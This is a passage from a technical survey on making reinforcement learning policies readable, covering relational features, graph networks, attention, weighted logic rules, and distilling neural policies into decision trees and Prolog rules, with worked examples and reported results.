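In Tetris, Driessens and colleagues used an ordinary kernel based on features such as column heights and holes. The program improved over the first few games and then got worse. Many of the stored states were almost combinations of one another, so very different coefficients fitted them almost equally well and small numerical errors became large. The same ambiguity arose with $f_1$ and $f_2$, but here it involves stored examples instead of features. They solved the problem by basing predictions only on examples that are not approximately combinations of earlier ones, which also shortens the sum.

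### Ways to make a sum readable

One remedy is sparsity, which means making most weights zero. Lipton mentions the common claim that sparse linear models are more interpretable than dense ones. In the blocks example, allowing only one feature rules out $3 + f_1 + 2f_2$ and leaves $5 - f_1$ and $4 + f_2$, which both have a sensible reading. But the lasso, the usual way to produce a sparse model, penalises the total absolute size of the weights, which does not force the model to use a single feature. The function $4.5 - 0.5f_1 + 0.5f_2$ has the same penalty as either of the one-feature functions.

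Features that never overlap remove the ambiguity. In a tree with one test, the value is 5 if $a$ is clear and 4 if it is not, and each number is a forecast. The drawback, as before, is the size of the tree. *Fitted Q-Learning for Relational Domains* (2020) describes a compromise called gradient boosting, which adds up many relational trees and treats each path from root to leaf as a feature. Only one path applies in each tree, but each leaf in a tree after the first holds a correction to the errors of the earlier trees, which makes little sense without those trees.

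Overlap is arguably harmless if the features can vary independently. In the SysAdmin sum with one weight per machine, several features are usually true at once, but any machine can be up or down regardless of the others, so only one set of weights produces a given function. In the blocks example, the problem is that $f_1$ determines $f_2$. An engineer can test sampled states for such dependence before trusting a weight. Relational features often fail this test, because facts such as "on", "above" and "clear" constrain one another.

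The natural defence of kernels is that they allow predictions to be explained by similar past cases. Lipton compares this to a doctor who cites case studies to support a treatment. An operator could look at the most similar stored moves and their Q-values, which do enter the calculation. People would probably expect the new value to lie between those of the similar cases, but it doesn't have to. In the numerical example, a new pair with similarities of 0.95 and 0.65 gets a Q-value of 1.04, higher than both stored values. A list of similar cases is therefore useful evidence about a prediction but does not fully explain it.

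### General policies over a few learned features

A policy can also be written as short rules over features if it uses no weights and depends only on whether each feature is zero and whether an action raises or lowers it. Planning researchers use this idea to write general policies, which solve all problems of a given kind whatever objects they contain. *Features, Projections, and Representation Change for Generalized Planning* (2018) expresses such policies with abstract actions, such as "reduce the number of blocks above $x$". It leaves finding the features automatically as a challenge.

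Bonet, Francès and Geffner (2018), in *Learning Features and Abstract Actions for Computing Generalized Plans*, take up the challenge. Their program combines the predicates of a domain into a pool of candidate features and samples transitions from a few small problems. It then looks for the cheapest set of features that meets two conditions:

- The features distinguish goal states from other states.
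- If two states look the same, meaning that the same features are zero in both, then a change that an action can make to the features in one state must also be possible in the other.

To make the search manageable, they apply the second condition only to changes that occur in sample plans. A planner then computes a policy using the selected features.

For the goal clear(x), the program needed one problem with five blocks and selected three of 322 candidate features: whether the robot is holding a block, whether it is holding $x$, and the number of blocks above $x$. The policy repeatedly picks up a block above $x$ and puts it aside until none are left. For collecting rewards on a grid with obstacles, the program selected two of 280 candidates, the number of rewards left and the distance to the nearest one. The policy repeatedly moves to the nearest reward and collects it.

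These policies have no weights with misleading signs, but the program still has to choose between features that have the same values on its examples. If the training states never have more than one block above $a$, "blocks above $a$" and "blocks directly on $a$" are always equal, and the program discards one as redundant. A policy based on "blocks directly on $a$" would fail with two blocks above $a$, because no single move would reduce the number of blocks directly on $a$.

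Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies From Examples*, scale the approach to pools of hundreds of thousands of features. Their program selects features that generalise the plans an ordinary planner finds for some training problems. For the goal clear(A), where $n$ is the number of blocks above A, the robot picks up a block so that $n$ falls if it is holding nothing, and puts down the block if it is holding one. This policy resembles Fern and colleagues' two rules for clearing red blocks.

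By convention, a feature stays the same unless the rule mentions a change to it. The second rule therefore forbids putting the block back above A, but a reader who does not know the convention would miss this. If the rule allowed $n$ to change, the robot could pick up and replace the same block forever. The method produces only policies whose form rules out such loops.

Some of the policies it found are:

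| Problem | Candidate features | Selected features | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear a block | 13,579 | 2 | 2 |
| Carry balls to another room | 6,154 | 3 | 4 |
| Put one block on another | 183,322 | 4 | 7 |
| Rearrange blocks into given towers | 100,897 | 7 | 24 |
| Sokoban (pushing a stone to a target) | 115,214 | 15 | 50 |

Bonet and Geffner found policies for 20 of 34 domains, and 13 of the 20 have eight rules or fewer. The tower policy, learned with ten blocks, solved all the test problems with 20 to 45 blocks, although it occasionally needed a short search to find its next step. The Sokoban policy is the longest, and they consider it badly overfitted to its eight training puzzles. Of the 14 failures, 11 occurred because the pool lacked a feature the policy needed. Fern and colleagues' two longest decision lists failed for the same reason.

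The shorter policies are simulatable and most of their parts have a plain meaning, but like other policies they do not predict reward. The experiments used problems with a goal and deterministic actions, so they do not show whether the approach works for SysAdmin.

Bonet and colleagues' program outputs "the number of blocks above $x$" as $|\exists on^+.C_x|$, and the researchers supplied the plain names. They call their features and policies transparent, but a reader without those names would have to work out what each feature counts before the rules made sense.

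## Graph networks, attention and neural logic policies

Bonet and colleagues' program describes each feature with a formula, which a person can translate into words. A neural network also learns features, but it stores them as lists of numbers with no formula to translate. Some designs are meant to keep part of this readability by building the network around objects and relations, or by letting it adjust logical rules. How readable the policy remains depends on which of its parts still have names after training.

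### A message-passing policy for SysAdmin

A graph network is a neural network that works on a graph of nodes and edges. Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2020), in *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks*, use one as a policy for relational problems. For SysAdmin, the graph has one node per machine and an edge from each machine to every machine that depends on it. Each node starts with a single bit for up or down, which the policy converts into a vector of 32 numbers. An extra global vector, also with 32 numbers, represents the whole state. The policy then makes five passes over the graph, each with its own weights:

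1. Each machine receives a message from every machine it depends on. The message is 32 numbers computed from the sender's vector.
2. The machine combines its messages by taking the highest value in each of the 32 positions.
3. It computes a new vector from the combined message, its old vector and the global vector.
4. The policy updates the global vector with a weighted average over all the machines.

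Finally, a decoder uses the global vector to choose between doing nothing and rebooting. If it chooses to reboot, it turns each machine's vector into a score and the scores into probabilities.

Some parts of this policy have an obvious meaning:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Node | A machine |
| Starting bit | Whether the machine is up |
| Edge | One machine depends on another |
| Output | The probability of rebooting a machine |
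| The 32 numbers in each vector | None that anyone has assigned |
| Weights | None that anyone has assigned |

Glanois and colleagues' grade of "partially decomposable" fits graph networks because a reader understands the inputs and outputs but not the calculation in between.

The published layer sizes are enough to estimate the work for one decision. In a one-way ring of ten machines, each pass takes about this many multiplications:

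| Step | Calculation | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 10 edges × 32 × 32 | 10,240 |
| New machine vectors | 10 machines × 96 × 32 | 30,720 |
| Weighted average | 10 machines × (32 + 32 × 32 + 32) | 10,880 |
| New global vector | 64 × 32 | 2,048 |

Five passes take about 270,000 multiplications. At ten seconds each, a person would need a month without sleep to choose one reboot.

The model has about 36,000 weights regardless of the number of machines, because all machines share the same weights. In this respect it resembles a lifted rule. But with 160 machines, a decision takes about 4.2 million multiplications.

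Sharing also lets the policy transfer. After Janisch and colleagues trained it on ten machines, it did almost as well on 160 machines as policies trained for that size. In their blocks world, a policy trained on five blocks solved 98% of problems with ten blocks, 78% with 20 and 54% with 30. Fern and colleagues' 11 readable rules solved every 50-block problem in their own test, although the two tests used different step limits and ways of generating problems.

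Janisch and colleagues also tested a version of SysAdmin in which the administrator can reboot any number of machines at once, with a penalty of 0.75 for each. They plotted the policy's reboot probabilities on a diagram of the machines to see what it had learned, which they could not have determined from its weights. The policy rebooted machines that were down and some working machines that were likely to fail. For example, a working machine whose three dependencies are all down stays up with probability only $0.9 \times 1/4 = 0.225$. Yet the policy had no significant advantage over the one-sentence rule "reboot every machine that is down".

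*Symbolic Network* (Garg, Bajpai and Mausam, 2020) presents a similar policy, SymNet, whose edges have a more exact meaning. SymNet builds its graph from the problem's dynamic Bayesian network. Two nodes share an edge if a variable of one directly affects a variable of the other, and each type of action has its own set of edges. A node can also represent several objects together, such as the two coordinates of a cell in a burning forest. Each type of action has its own decoder, such as one that scores all reboots or one that scores all attempts to put out a fire. Each score therefore has a named meaning, although the vectors do not.

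Garg and colleagues trained SymNet on small problems from nine domains and tested it on 54 larger ones. On a scale from 0 for random actions to 1 for the best method they tried, it scored above 0.9 on 40 of them. PROST, a planner that runs a new search before each action, was substantially better in five of the nine domains. Garg and colleagues suspect that earlier relational planners had limited success because their trees, rules and weighted features could not represent good enough policies. If they are right, replacing SymNet's unreadable vectors with a readable form would reduce reward somewhat.

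### Two-variable logic

A policy that uses message passing can still be readable. Suppose the goal is to clear block $a$, and picking up a block and putting it down are separate actions. With $n$ blocks above $a$ and an empty hand, the shortest plan takes $2n-1$ actions. A tiny graph network can compute $n$. Each block stores a number, initially 0. On each pass, every block that has another on top of it changes its number to the upper block's number plus one. If $d$ is on $c$ and $c$ is on $a$, then $a$ stores 1 after the first pass and 2 after the second, so the plan takes three actions: pick up $d$, put it down and pick up $c$. A person can work through this network by hand, and each block's final number is the count of blocks above it.

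Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2021), in *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict the length of the shortest plan in tasks like this one. The networks make 30 passes over vectors of 32 numbers. Half of each starting vector is random, which helps a network tell similar objects apart. A person would have to begin the calculation by drawing 16 random numbers for each block.

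They chose tasks whose correct value function they could write in logic, so that they could predict where the networks would fail. This logic, $C_2$, has only two variables but can count. It can express "machine $x$ has at least two neighbours that are down". It can also describe long chains, because a formula can reuse a variable once the old object is no longer needed. It cannot express "three machines are all connected to one another", which requires keeping track of three objects at once. According to a theorem from 2020, a basic graph network can compute a logical property of a node exactly when the property can be expressed in a part of $C_2$ where every step follows an edge. A network with a global vector can compute every node property in $C_2$.

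The results matched the theory closely. The best version of the network, which combines messages by taking a smooth maximum, produced policies that solved all 306 test problems, 300 of them with the shortest possible plan. The other six problems were all in Rovers, where each vehicle has its own map, so checking whether vehicle $r$ can drive from $x$ to $y$ involves three objects.

To confirm that separate maps were the cause, Ståhlberg and colleagues designed a task in which robot vacuum cleaners must clean one spot, with 20 test problems in each version:

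| Version | Solved with the shortest plan |
|---|---|
| Each robot has its own map | 1 |
| Each robot has its own map, at most five robots | 4 |
| All robots share one map | 20 |

An engineer can use this result before training by checking whether the task needs a property with three variables. The theorem guarantees that some network computes a given formula, but it doesn't provide a way to read a formula from a trained network's weights.

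Ståhlberg and colleagues looked for such a connection by testing whether hand-written features could be predicted from numbers in the last layers of the network. For the goal of putting one block on another, a linear formula did not do very well at predicting the number of blocks above each of the two (error 0.96 over all six features). When they replaced those two counts with their sum, the error fell to 0.23, so they concluded that the network had learned the sum. This is weaker evidence about the internal calculation than it seems, because the length of the plan is roughly twice the sum and the formula could use the network's own output. The test also requires a person to know which features to look for.

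People can overcome the three-variable limit by adding predicates to the vocabulary. In *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022) added derived facts to the state, such as chains of relations, and the networks then learned policies for tasks they could not solve before. Driessens and colleagues gave their tree learner the predicate "above" for much the same reason. The alternative is to give vectors to groups of objects. *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (2024) describes this as a known way to extend what graph networks can express. But 50 objects form 2,500 ordered pairs, so this approach adds many more unnamed vectors, whereas a derived fact has a readable definition.

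### Attention between objects

A graph network must be given the relations in advance. *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018) uses a network that learns to find them in an image, and tests it on Box-World, a room of 12 by 12 cells with coloured keys and locked boxes. A key opens a box with a lock of the same colour. Most boxes contain another key, but one contains a gem, which is the goal. Each key works only once, and opening a wrong box makes the level unsolvable.

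The network treats each position in the processed image as an object and computes three vectors for it, $q$, $k$ and $v$. It then updates object $i$ with a weighted average of all the objects' $v$ vectors:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad a_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the $q$ and $k$ vectors. The $w_{ij}$ are attention weights. If object $i$ has scores of 2, 0 and 0 with three objects, the weights are about 79%, 11% and 11%. The network computes several sets of weights in parallel, called heads.

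In one attention head, each key attended mostly to the locks it could open, and in another, mostly to the agent's position. Because keys and locks have matching colours, the first pattern could have been simple colour matching. Zambaldi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with arbitrary codes in place of colours, and keys still attended to the right locks. They concluded that the network's internal computations were interpretable.

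Its behaviour on new levels supports this reading. In training, solutions involved at most four boxes. The network with attention solved more than 88% of levels whose solutions involved six, eight or ten boxes, while a network without attention solved 5% of the six-box levels and none of the others. When the solution required a pairing of key and lock that had never been part of a solution in training, the network with attention solved 97% of levels and the one without it solved 13%.

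A large attention weight does not necessarily mean a large influence on the output. An object that gets 90% of the weight contributes nothing to the average if its value vector $v$ is zero. If two objects have the same $v$, swapping their weights leaves the average unchanged.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found both kinds of mismatch in networks that process text. In one example, a network classified a film review as negative and gave a large weight to the word "waste". When Jain and Wallace moved the weight to "was", the network's score remained 0.01. Across the reviews in one dataset, the ranking of words by attention agreed only weakly with the ranking by effect on the output, with a correlation of about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was about 0.65 for a simpler network, which processes each word separately before averaging. In the more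 complex network, each word's vector already contains information about the surrounding words, so a weight on "was" may partly be a weight on "waste". The same problem arises in Box-World from the second round of attention onwards, because each object's vector is by then a mixture of several objects.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights by hand, one text at a time, without showing that any trained network would produce the altered weights. They argue that attention provides one of several possible explanations. They gave a trained network's attention weights to a simpler model that looks at each word in isolation. On film reviews, the simpler model scored 0.905 with these weights and 0.863 with equal weights (1 is perfect). It scored only 0.700 with weights from a network that Wiegreffe and Pinter had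 trained to make similar predictions with very different attention. The original weights therefore carry information about which words matter.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method for training misleading attention worked for classification but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested whether attention increased people's trust in and reliance on the model, using only tasks where attention agrees well with other measures of importance. They concluded that attention still could not serve as an explanation.

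None of these four studies involved reinforcement learning. But a policy that chooses among four moves is closer to classification than to answering questions, so the objection probably applies to Box-World. The maps and the new levels together are reasonable evidence that the network represents which key opens which lock. A more direct test would change the weights between a key and its lock and check whether the agent goes to a different box. Even a faithful map would show only part of the calculation. With 144 cells, one head can have up to 20,736 weights in each round, and the published example shows the weights for only five objects.

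### Rules with weights

Neural logic policies start from readable rules and adjust them with the training methods used for neural networks. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to Jiang and Luo's *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which brought differentiable logic programming into reinforcement learning. In a differentiable policy, small changes in the numerical parameters produce small changes in the output, so training can improve the policy step by step. NUDGE (2023) uses a neural network to guide the search for rules, and BlendRL (2025) combines the rules with an ordinary neural policy.

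One rule for Kangaroo, an Atari game in which the player climbs ladders to reach a child at the top, is "go right if the player is left of a ladder". In ordinary logic the condition is true or false. In these systems it has a truth value between 0 and 1, and the rule has a weight. Suppose that the strength of a rule is its weight times the truth value of its condition:

| Rule | Weight | Truth value | Strength |
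|---|---|---|---|
| Go right if left of a ladder | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Go up if on a ladder | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

The second rule wins although its condition is less true, which a reader could not tell from the wording alone. A reader of Fern and colleagues' decision lists can stop at the first rule that applies, but a reader of weighted rules has to evaluate every rule for every ladder on the screen and compare the results. Two rules are easy to simulate on paper, but the work grows with the number of rules and objects.

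BlendRL adds a second mixture. Its action probabilities are

$$\pi = \beta\, \pi_{\text{neural}} + (1-\beta)\, \pi_{\text{logic}}$$

where $\beta$ depends on the state. Suppose that the rules favour going right over jumping by 70% to 30%, and the neural policy favours jumping by 90% to 10%. At $\beta = 0.6$, the agent jumps with probability $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.66$. At $\beta = 0.2$ the probability is 0.42, and going right becomes more likely. Someone who simulates the rules perfectly would predict the wrong action in the first case. To predict correctly they would also have to compute the neural policy's output, which comes from a large network that processes images.

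In defence of this design, $\beta$ can itself come from rules. In Kangaroo, these rules give control to the neural policy when a monkey or a thrown coconut is close, and to the logical rules when nothing is around. An operator who knows this can tell when the logical rules should apply. However, the handover is gradual, and the training objective includes a small bonus for keeping $\beta$ away from 0 and 1, so the neural policy tends to keep some influence even when the player is in no danger.

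### Predicates that a network computes

In a rule such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder", the meaning of "left of" varies by game. In Kangaroo, it should apply only when the player is on the same platform as the ladder, because moving right on another platform does not lead to it. In Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, height makes no difference. In Skiing, the player has to judge their position relative to flags further down the slope. Earlier systems relied on people to write a separate definition for each game.

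GRAIL learns these definitions. Each predicate is a small neural network that takes the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects and returns a truth value. A language model first writes a general version of each predicate as a short Python function. During training, GRAIL rewards the agent for its game score and penalises each predicate for differing from its Python version at each point on a 49 by 49 grid. The penalty can fade over time so that the predicates can adapt to the game.

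Shindo and colleagues first tested the rules without any neural policy or enemies:

| Source of the predicates | Score in Kangaroo | Score in Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| Claude's Python functions, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| GPT-4o's Python functions, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL, starting from Claude | 3,625 | 981 |
| GRAIL, starting from GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 |

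GRAIL scored close to the experts, and its predicates became more useful as they moved away from the general versions. In Skiing, "left of the flag" came to describe a position left of the flag and some distance uphill from it, where a skier has to start steering.

The scores are weak evidence that the predicates mean what their names suggest. In Seaquest, predicates learned from reward alone scored almost as well as the experts', although nothing in their training tied them to their names. Some learned predicates in Kangaroo were wrong. "Left of ladder" was sometimes true for a ladder on a different platform, and "on ladder" was biased towards the top platform, probably because reaching it earns a large reward. Shindo and colleagues say that such errors typically occur when the penalty is too small.

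The rule's text is the same whether the predicate is right or wrong, so someone who reads only the rules would consider every version of the policy equally decomposable. Under Lipton's definition, a condition with a familiar name but an incorrect or unknown definition does not qualify as decomposable.

Evaluating such a condition by hand is also slow. The network for each predicate has layers of 64 and 32 units, so computing one truth value takes 2,208 multiplications, or about six hours at ten seconds each. With three ladders on the screen, applying a ten-word rule takes about 18 hours, because the reader has to evaluate the predicate for each ladder.

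But a person can check a predicate without doing this arithmetic. Because the predicate has only two inputs, a program can plot its value for every position of the player around a ladder, and the person can compare the plot with the predicate's name. Shindo and colleagues found the errors this way. A predicate that passes the check has a known meaning even though nobody can simulate the network behind it. The method works only for predicates with very few inputs. "Between" relates three objects and would need four inputs, so a grid of the same fineness would have 5.8 million points.

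In the full games, with enemies and a neural policy, the agents with the highest scores were not the best at the main task. GRAIL's best agent in Kangaroo scored 8,155, the highest of any method, but reached the child only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 for the agent with expert predicates. In Seaquest, the agent with expert predicates had the highest score but never rescued a full set of divers, while one version of GRAIL did so about once per episode. Readable rules about ladders or divers therefore don't guarantee that the combined agent will try to reach the child or rescue the divers.

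### Named inputs and the Pong agent

Named inputs can reveal that a policy relies on the wrong information, even when its decisions are hard to follow. Shindo and colleagues cite a case from Pong that Delfosse and others published in 2024, in which neural networks trained on the game often followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. A policy that does this can play well because the opponent's paddle usually moves to the ball's height, but it generalises poorly to slightly changed versions of the game.

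The 2024 paper is about concept bottlenecks, policies in which every decision passes through a layer of named quantities, such as the height of the ball. Such a policy might contain the rule "move up if the opponent's paddle is higher than yours". The rule is simulatable, and each part has a plain meaning. Anyone who knows tennis can see that it is wrong because it follows the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. A network that takes pixels as input could follow the same strategy, but none of its weights would be labelled as the opponent's paddle.

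An engineer could also discover the problem by holding the opponent's paddle still and watching the agent miss. Named inputs make it easier to think of that test, but someone still has to know which inputs ought to matter, and a bottleneck can reveal only mistakes that involve the quantities it includes.

The choice of named inputs also affects performance. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, compared two ways of giving a network the positions of objects. One uses coordinates on the screen. The other uses distances from an anchor, usually the player, so that a cauldron might be "5 pixels to the right" wherever the player is standing. They trained the same networks with both on 13 Atari games, and report scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level:

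| Network | Screen coordinates | Distances from the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (a network based on attention) | 0.54 | 1.10 |
| Ordinary network | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A network that received only pixels scored 0.69. Readable inputs led to a lower score than this when they were screen coordinates and a higher score when they were distances. When Derstroff and colleagues changed the games after training, for instance by moving platforms, the transformer lost 4% of its score with distances and 30% with screen coordinates.

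They did not measure interpretability, but using distances as inputs should also make readable policies shorter. A decision tree that compares one input at a time with a threshold can test whether the cauldron is to the right of the player in one step if the distance is an input. With screen coordinates, it needs a different threshold for each position of the player. This fits Kohler and colleagues' results, which also suggested that the state variables matter.

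A graph network could also work with distances between objects, but it would need one for every pair. For 20 objects that is 190 distances, compared with 19 if the others are all measured from one anchor object. The other 171 are easy to recover by subtraction. If the cauldron is 5 pixels to the right of the player and an enemy is 8 pixels to the right, the enemy is 3 pixels to the right of the cauldron. Derstroff and colleagues did not test a graph network, so their results don't show which approach scores higher. Their method also depends on a person choosing a useful anchor, such as the ball in table football.

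### The case for networks

A network can be simulatable if it is small enough, as Lipton argued and the earlier 64-weight example showed. In the hand-built counter for the blocks world, every number also has a meaning. Training doesn't typically produce networks like these, because the usual methods reward a network for its results, not for short calculations or parts with separate functions.

A more practical defence is that people can understand a large network one part at a time. GRAIL assigns each part a role in advance and lets people check the result on a plot. Zambaldi and colleagues looked for such roles after training and found an attention head that matched keys to locks. GRAIL's approach provides stronger evidence, because a plot covers everything the part can do, while a map of attention weights covers one state. Both approaches leave the rest of the network unexplained, and a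 part with a clear role may interact with other parts in ways that the plot or map does not show.

People can also check what a network does without understanding how it works. A ring of ten machines has only 1,024 states. Janisch and colleagues report a speed of one millisecond per decision, so a computer can list the action that a graph network prefers in every state in about a second. An administrator could then search the list for states in which a machine is down and the policy does nothing. With 160 machines there are about $10^{48}$ states, which is too many to list, even though the network has the same weights.

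## Extracting rules from trained neural policies

A list of a network's actions, like the 1,024 entries for the ten-machine ring, can also serve as training data. In distillation, an engineer labels many states with the action that a trained network (the teacher) outputs, then fits a simpler policy (the student), such as a decision tree or a rule list, to the labelled states. The engineer needs to run the network but not to understand it. The roughly 40,000 policies that Kohler and colleagues compared were produced this way.

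### Choosing and weighting the training states

When there are too many states to list, the student can be trained on the states the teacher visits, but these may not include the states that the student's own mistakes lead to. A good SysAdmin policy, for example, reboots failed machines promptly, so its records contain few states with many machines down. A student trained on these records may make one bad choice, let the failures spread, and end up in states unlike any in its training data, where it will probably err again.

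Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyse this problem. If the student errs in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the teacher's states, its extra cost over $T$ steps can grow with $T^2\epsilon$ instead of $T\epsilon$. For example, suppose a student has a 1% chance of making its first error at each step and never recovers. Over 100 steps, it spends an average of 37 steps in error, compared with one if it recovered immediately.

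Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Run the teacher, and record the states it meets and the actions it takes.
2. Fit a student to the records.
3. Run the student and note the states it reaches.
4. Label those states with the teacher's actions and add them to the records.
5. Fit a new student to all the records and return to step 3. After a set number of rounds, keep the best student.

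In step 4, the teacher's output in effect shows whether the student's action matches the teacher's and, if not, what the student should have done (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025).

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, trained rule lists to imitate a neural network on LunarLander, with and without DAgger. The network scored 221. Lists trained only on the network's own states scored between −467 and −240, although more detailed lists agreed with the network more often on such states. With DAgger, the most detailed lists scored 155.

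Basic DAgger counts all errors equally. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) shows why this can be a mistake. Suppose a corridor has a prize of 29.5 at the right-hand end and a side door, one step before the left-hand end, that leads to a prize of 30. The best policy walks left and takes the door. A student that always walks left copies this policy at every step but one, yet misses the door and earns nothing, while a student that always walks right disagrees with it at every step but the last and earns 29.5.

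Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore weights each state by how much the worst action would cost there, according to the teacher's value function and Q-function:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

In the three-block state from the first section, the moves are worth 99, 98 and 97, so the weight is 2. If one move knocked over the blocks and ended the episode with no reward, the weight would be 99. VIPER follows the DAgger loop, but before fitting each tree it samples training states with probability proportional to their weights. A state with one disastrous action gets a high weight even if the student is unlikely to choose that action.

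On Pong, with the positions and velocities of the ball and paddle as inputs, the smallest trees that reached a given score had these sizes:

| Score (maximum 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

At ten seconds per test, a person could read the 769-node tree in about an hour and the 7,967-node tree in 11 hours. To gain the last point of the score, the VIPER tree has to be six times larger. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not offer the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

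### Fidelity, return and readability

Fidelity is how often the student chooses the same action as the teacher, and return is how much reward it earns. Neither determines the other, and neither shows whether a person can read the student. In the corridor, the student with the higher fidelity earns nothing. Garrido-Merchán's results include similar cases with trained networks:

| Task | Agreement with the network | Student's return | Network's return |
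|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole), 9 rules | about 90% | about 210 | 490 |
| DoorKey (a grid with a locked door), 9 rules | 91% | 0.950 | 0.966 |
| KeyDoor (a smaller grid task), rules edited after extraction | about 71% | 0.812 | about 0.71 |

The CartPole list is the easiest to read. It pushes the cart in the direction the pole is tipping, as a textbook would recommend. But its thresholds are coarse, and small errors build up until the pole falls. A list of about 34 rules with finer thresholds scored 473. A list with 90% agreement can therefore lose almost no reward or more than half of it, depending on how much mistakes matter in the task.

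### A network rewritten as Prolog rules

In KeyDoor, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 per step. The task has 16,944 reachable states, few enough that a program can query the network in each one.

Garrido-Merchán trained the networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and left them unchanged afterwards. GRAIL and similar systems instead train the rules themselves. A learning program then built an ordered list of rules one at a time, giving each rule up to three conditions and favoring rules that covered many states and rarely contradicted the network. It wrote the result in the logic programming language Prolog. Finally, it tried adding, moving or deleting rules, and kept a change only if the exact return increased.

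Fifteen of the networks were trained until they nearly always succeeded. For each of these, six extracted rules reached the optimal return of 0.8122 without edits, 0.038 higher than the networks' average return. Extracted rules can outperform the network they came from because a rule that covers many states overrides the network's isolated mistakes.

Another 15 networks stopped training early. The rules extracted from them typically scored 0.60 and did worse than the network in ten cases. After at most two edits, 14 of the 15 rule lists reached the optimum and the other scored 0.8108. The abstract reports optimal return in every seed (one training run with its own random start), but the detailed results show it in 29 of 30.

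The first rule in one of the edited lists is:

```
act(S, move(D)) :- dir_to(S, goal, D), !.
```

In state S, the agent moves in direction D if D is the first step on a shortest path to the goal. While the door is locked, there is no such path, so Prolog tries the later rules, which tell the agent to fetch the key and open the door. The exclamation mark stops the search once a rule has applied. Because D is a variable, one rule covers all four directions.

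The rule is short because the predicate "dir_to" hides a search through the grid, and the whole program is 133 lines long. A person with a picture of the room can see the path at once and easily apply the rule by eye. The predicate also has a plain meaning, which makes the rule decomposable.

Some of the learned rules are easy to understand but have no effect. In the printed list for DoorKey, "open the door if you are facing it and carrying the key" comes immediately before "open the door if you are facing it". Deleting the first rule would not change any action, but a reader who sees it could conclude that the policy checks for the key.

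Readable rules can make a policy easier to repair. Garrido-Merchán gave the language model Claude three of the poor lists from KeyDoor. Claude found that the rule for walking to the key did not apply next to the door, so an agent standing there without the key never fetched it. Claude wrote four changes, and all three lists reached the optimum. The random search had needed between 57 and 98 evaluations per list to do the same. Nobody could have made this diagnosis from the network's weights, although the test was small and a language model, not a person, read the rules.

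### Which disagreements cost reward

Garrido-Merchán also bounds the difference in return between the student and a network that always takes its most probable action. The usual worst-case bound is $2R_{\max}\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty in one step and $\epsilon$ is the share of the network's discounted time spent in states where the two disagree. In KeyDoor, $R_{\max}$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.99, so the bound is 19,800 times $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 5%, the bound is 990, although no policy can earn more than 1 in this task.

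The bound is so loose because it assumes that every disagreement is as costly as possible. An exact formula uses the actual costs:

$$J_N - J_S = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s \in D} d(s)\,\bigl[Q^S(s,a_N) - V^S(s)\bigr]$$

Here $J_N$ and $J_S$ are the returns of the network and the student, $D$ is the set of states where they disagree, and $d(s)$ is the share of discounted time the network spends in $s$. The bracket is what the student would gain by taking the network's action $a_N$ once and then continuing with its own policy. The "advantage-gap certificate" replaces each bracket with its absolute value to give an upper bound on the size of the difference in returns.

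Suppose there are two such states, the network spends 2% of its time in each, and the brackets are 0.01 and −0.03. The exact formula gives $100 \times (0.0002 - 0.0006) = -0.04$, so the student earns 0.04 more than the network. The certificate gives 0.08, and the worst-case bound gives 792.

For the fully trained networks, the certificate was typically 0.073, the same as the true difference, because none of the disagreements made the student perform worse. It was tighter than the worst-case bound by a median factor of about 13,700. For the unedited rules from the other networks, the certificate was 0.739 and the true difference was 0.366.

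Computing the certificate requires the student's exact value in every state where the student and the network disagree, and the network's exact state-visit frequencies. Anyone who has these can also compute both returns and subtract them, so the certificate is not needed to bound the difference. The individual terms of the sum are more useful, because an engineer can sort them to find the few disagreements that matter. The calculation also needs a known transition model and a state space small enough to list, which rules out tasks such as LunarLander.

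### Logical rules or better inputs

In DoorKey, Garrido-Merchán extracted students from networks trained on an 8×8 grid and then ran them on other sizes without retraining. Two trees received the same relational inputs as the Prolog rules, and two received the coordinates of the agent and the objects:

| Policy | Rules or leaves | 6×6 | 8×8 | 16×16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
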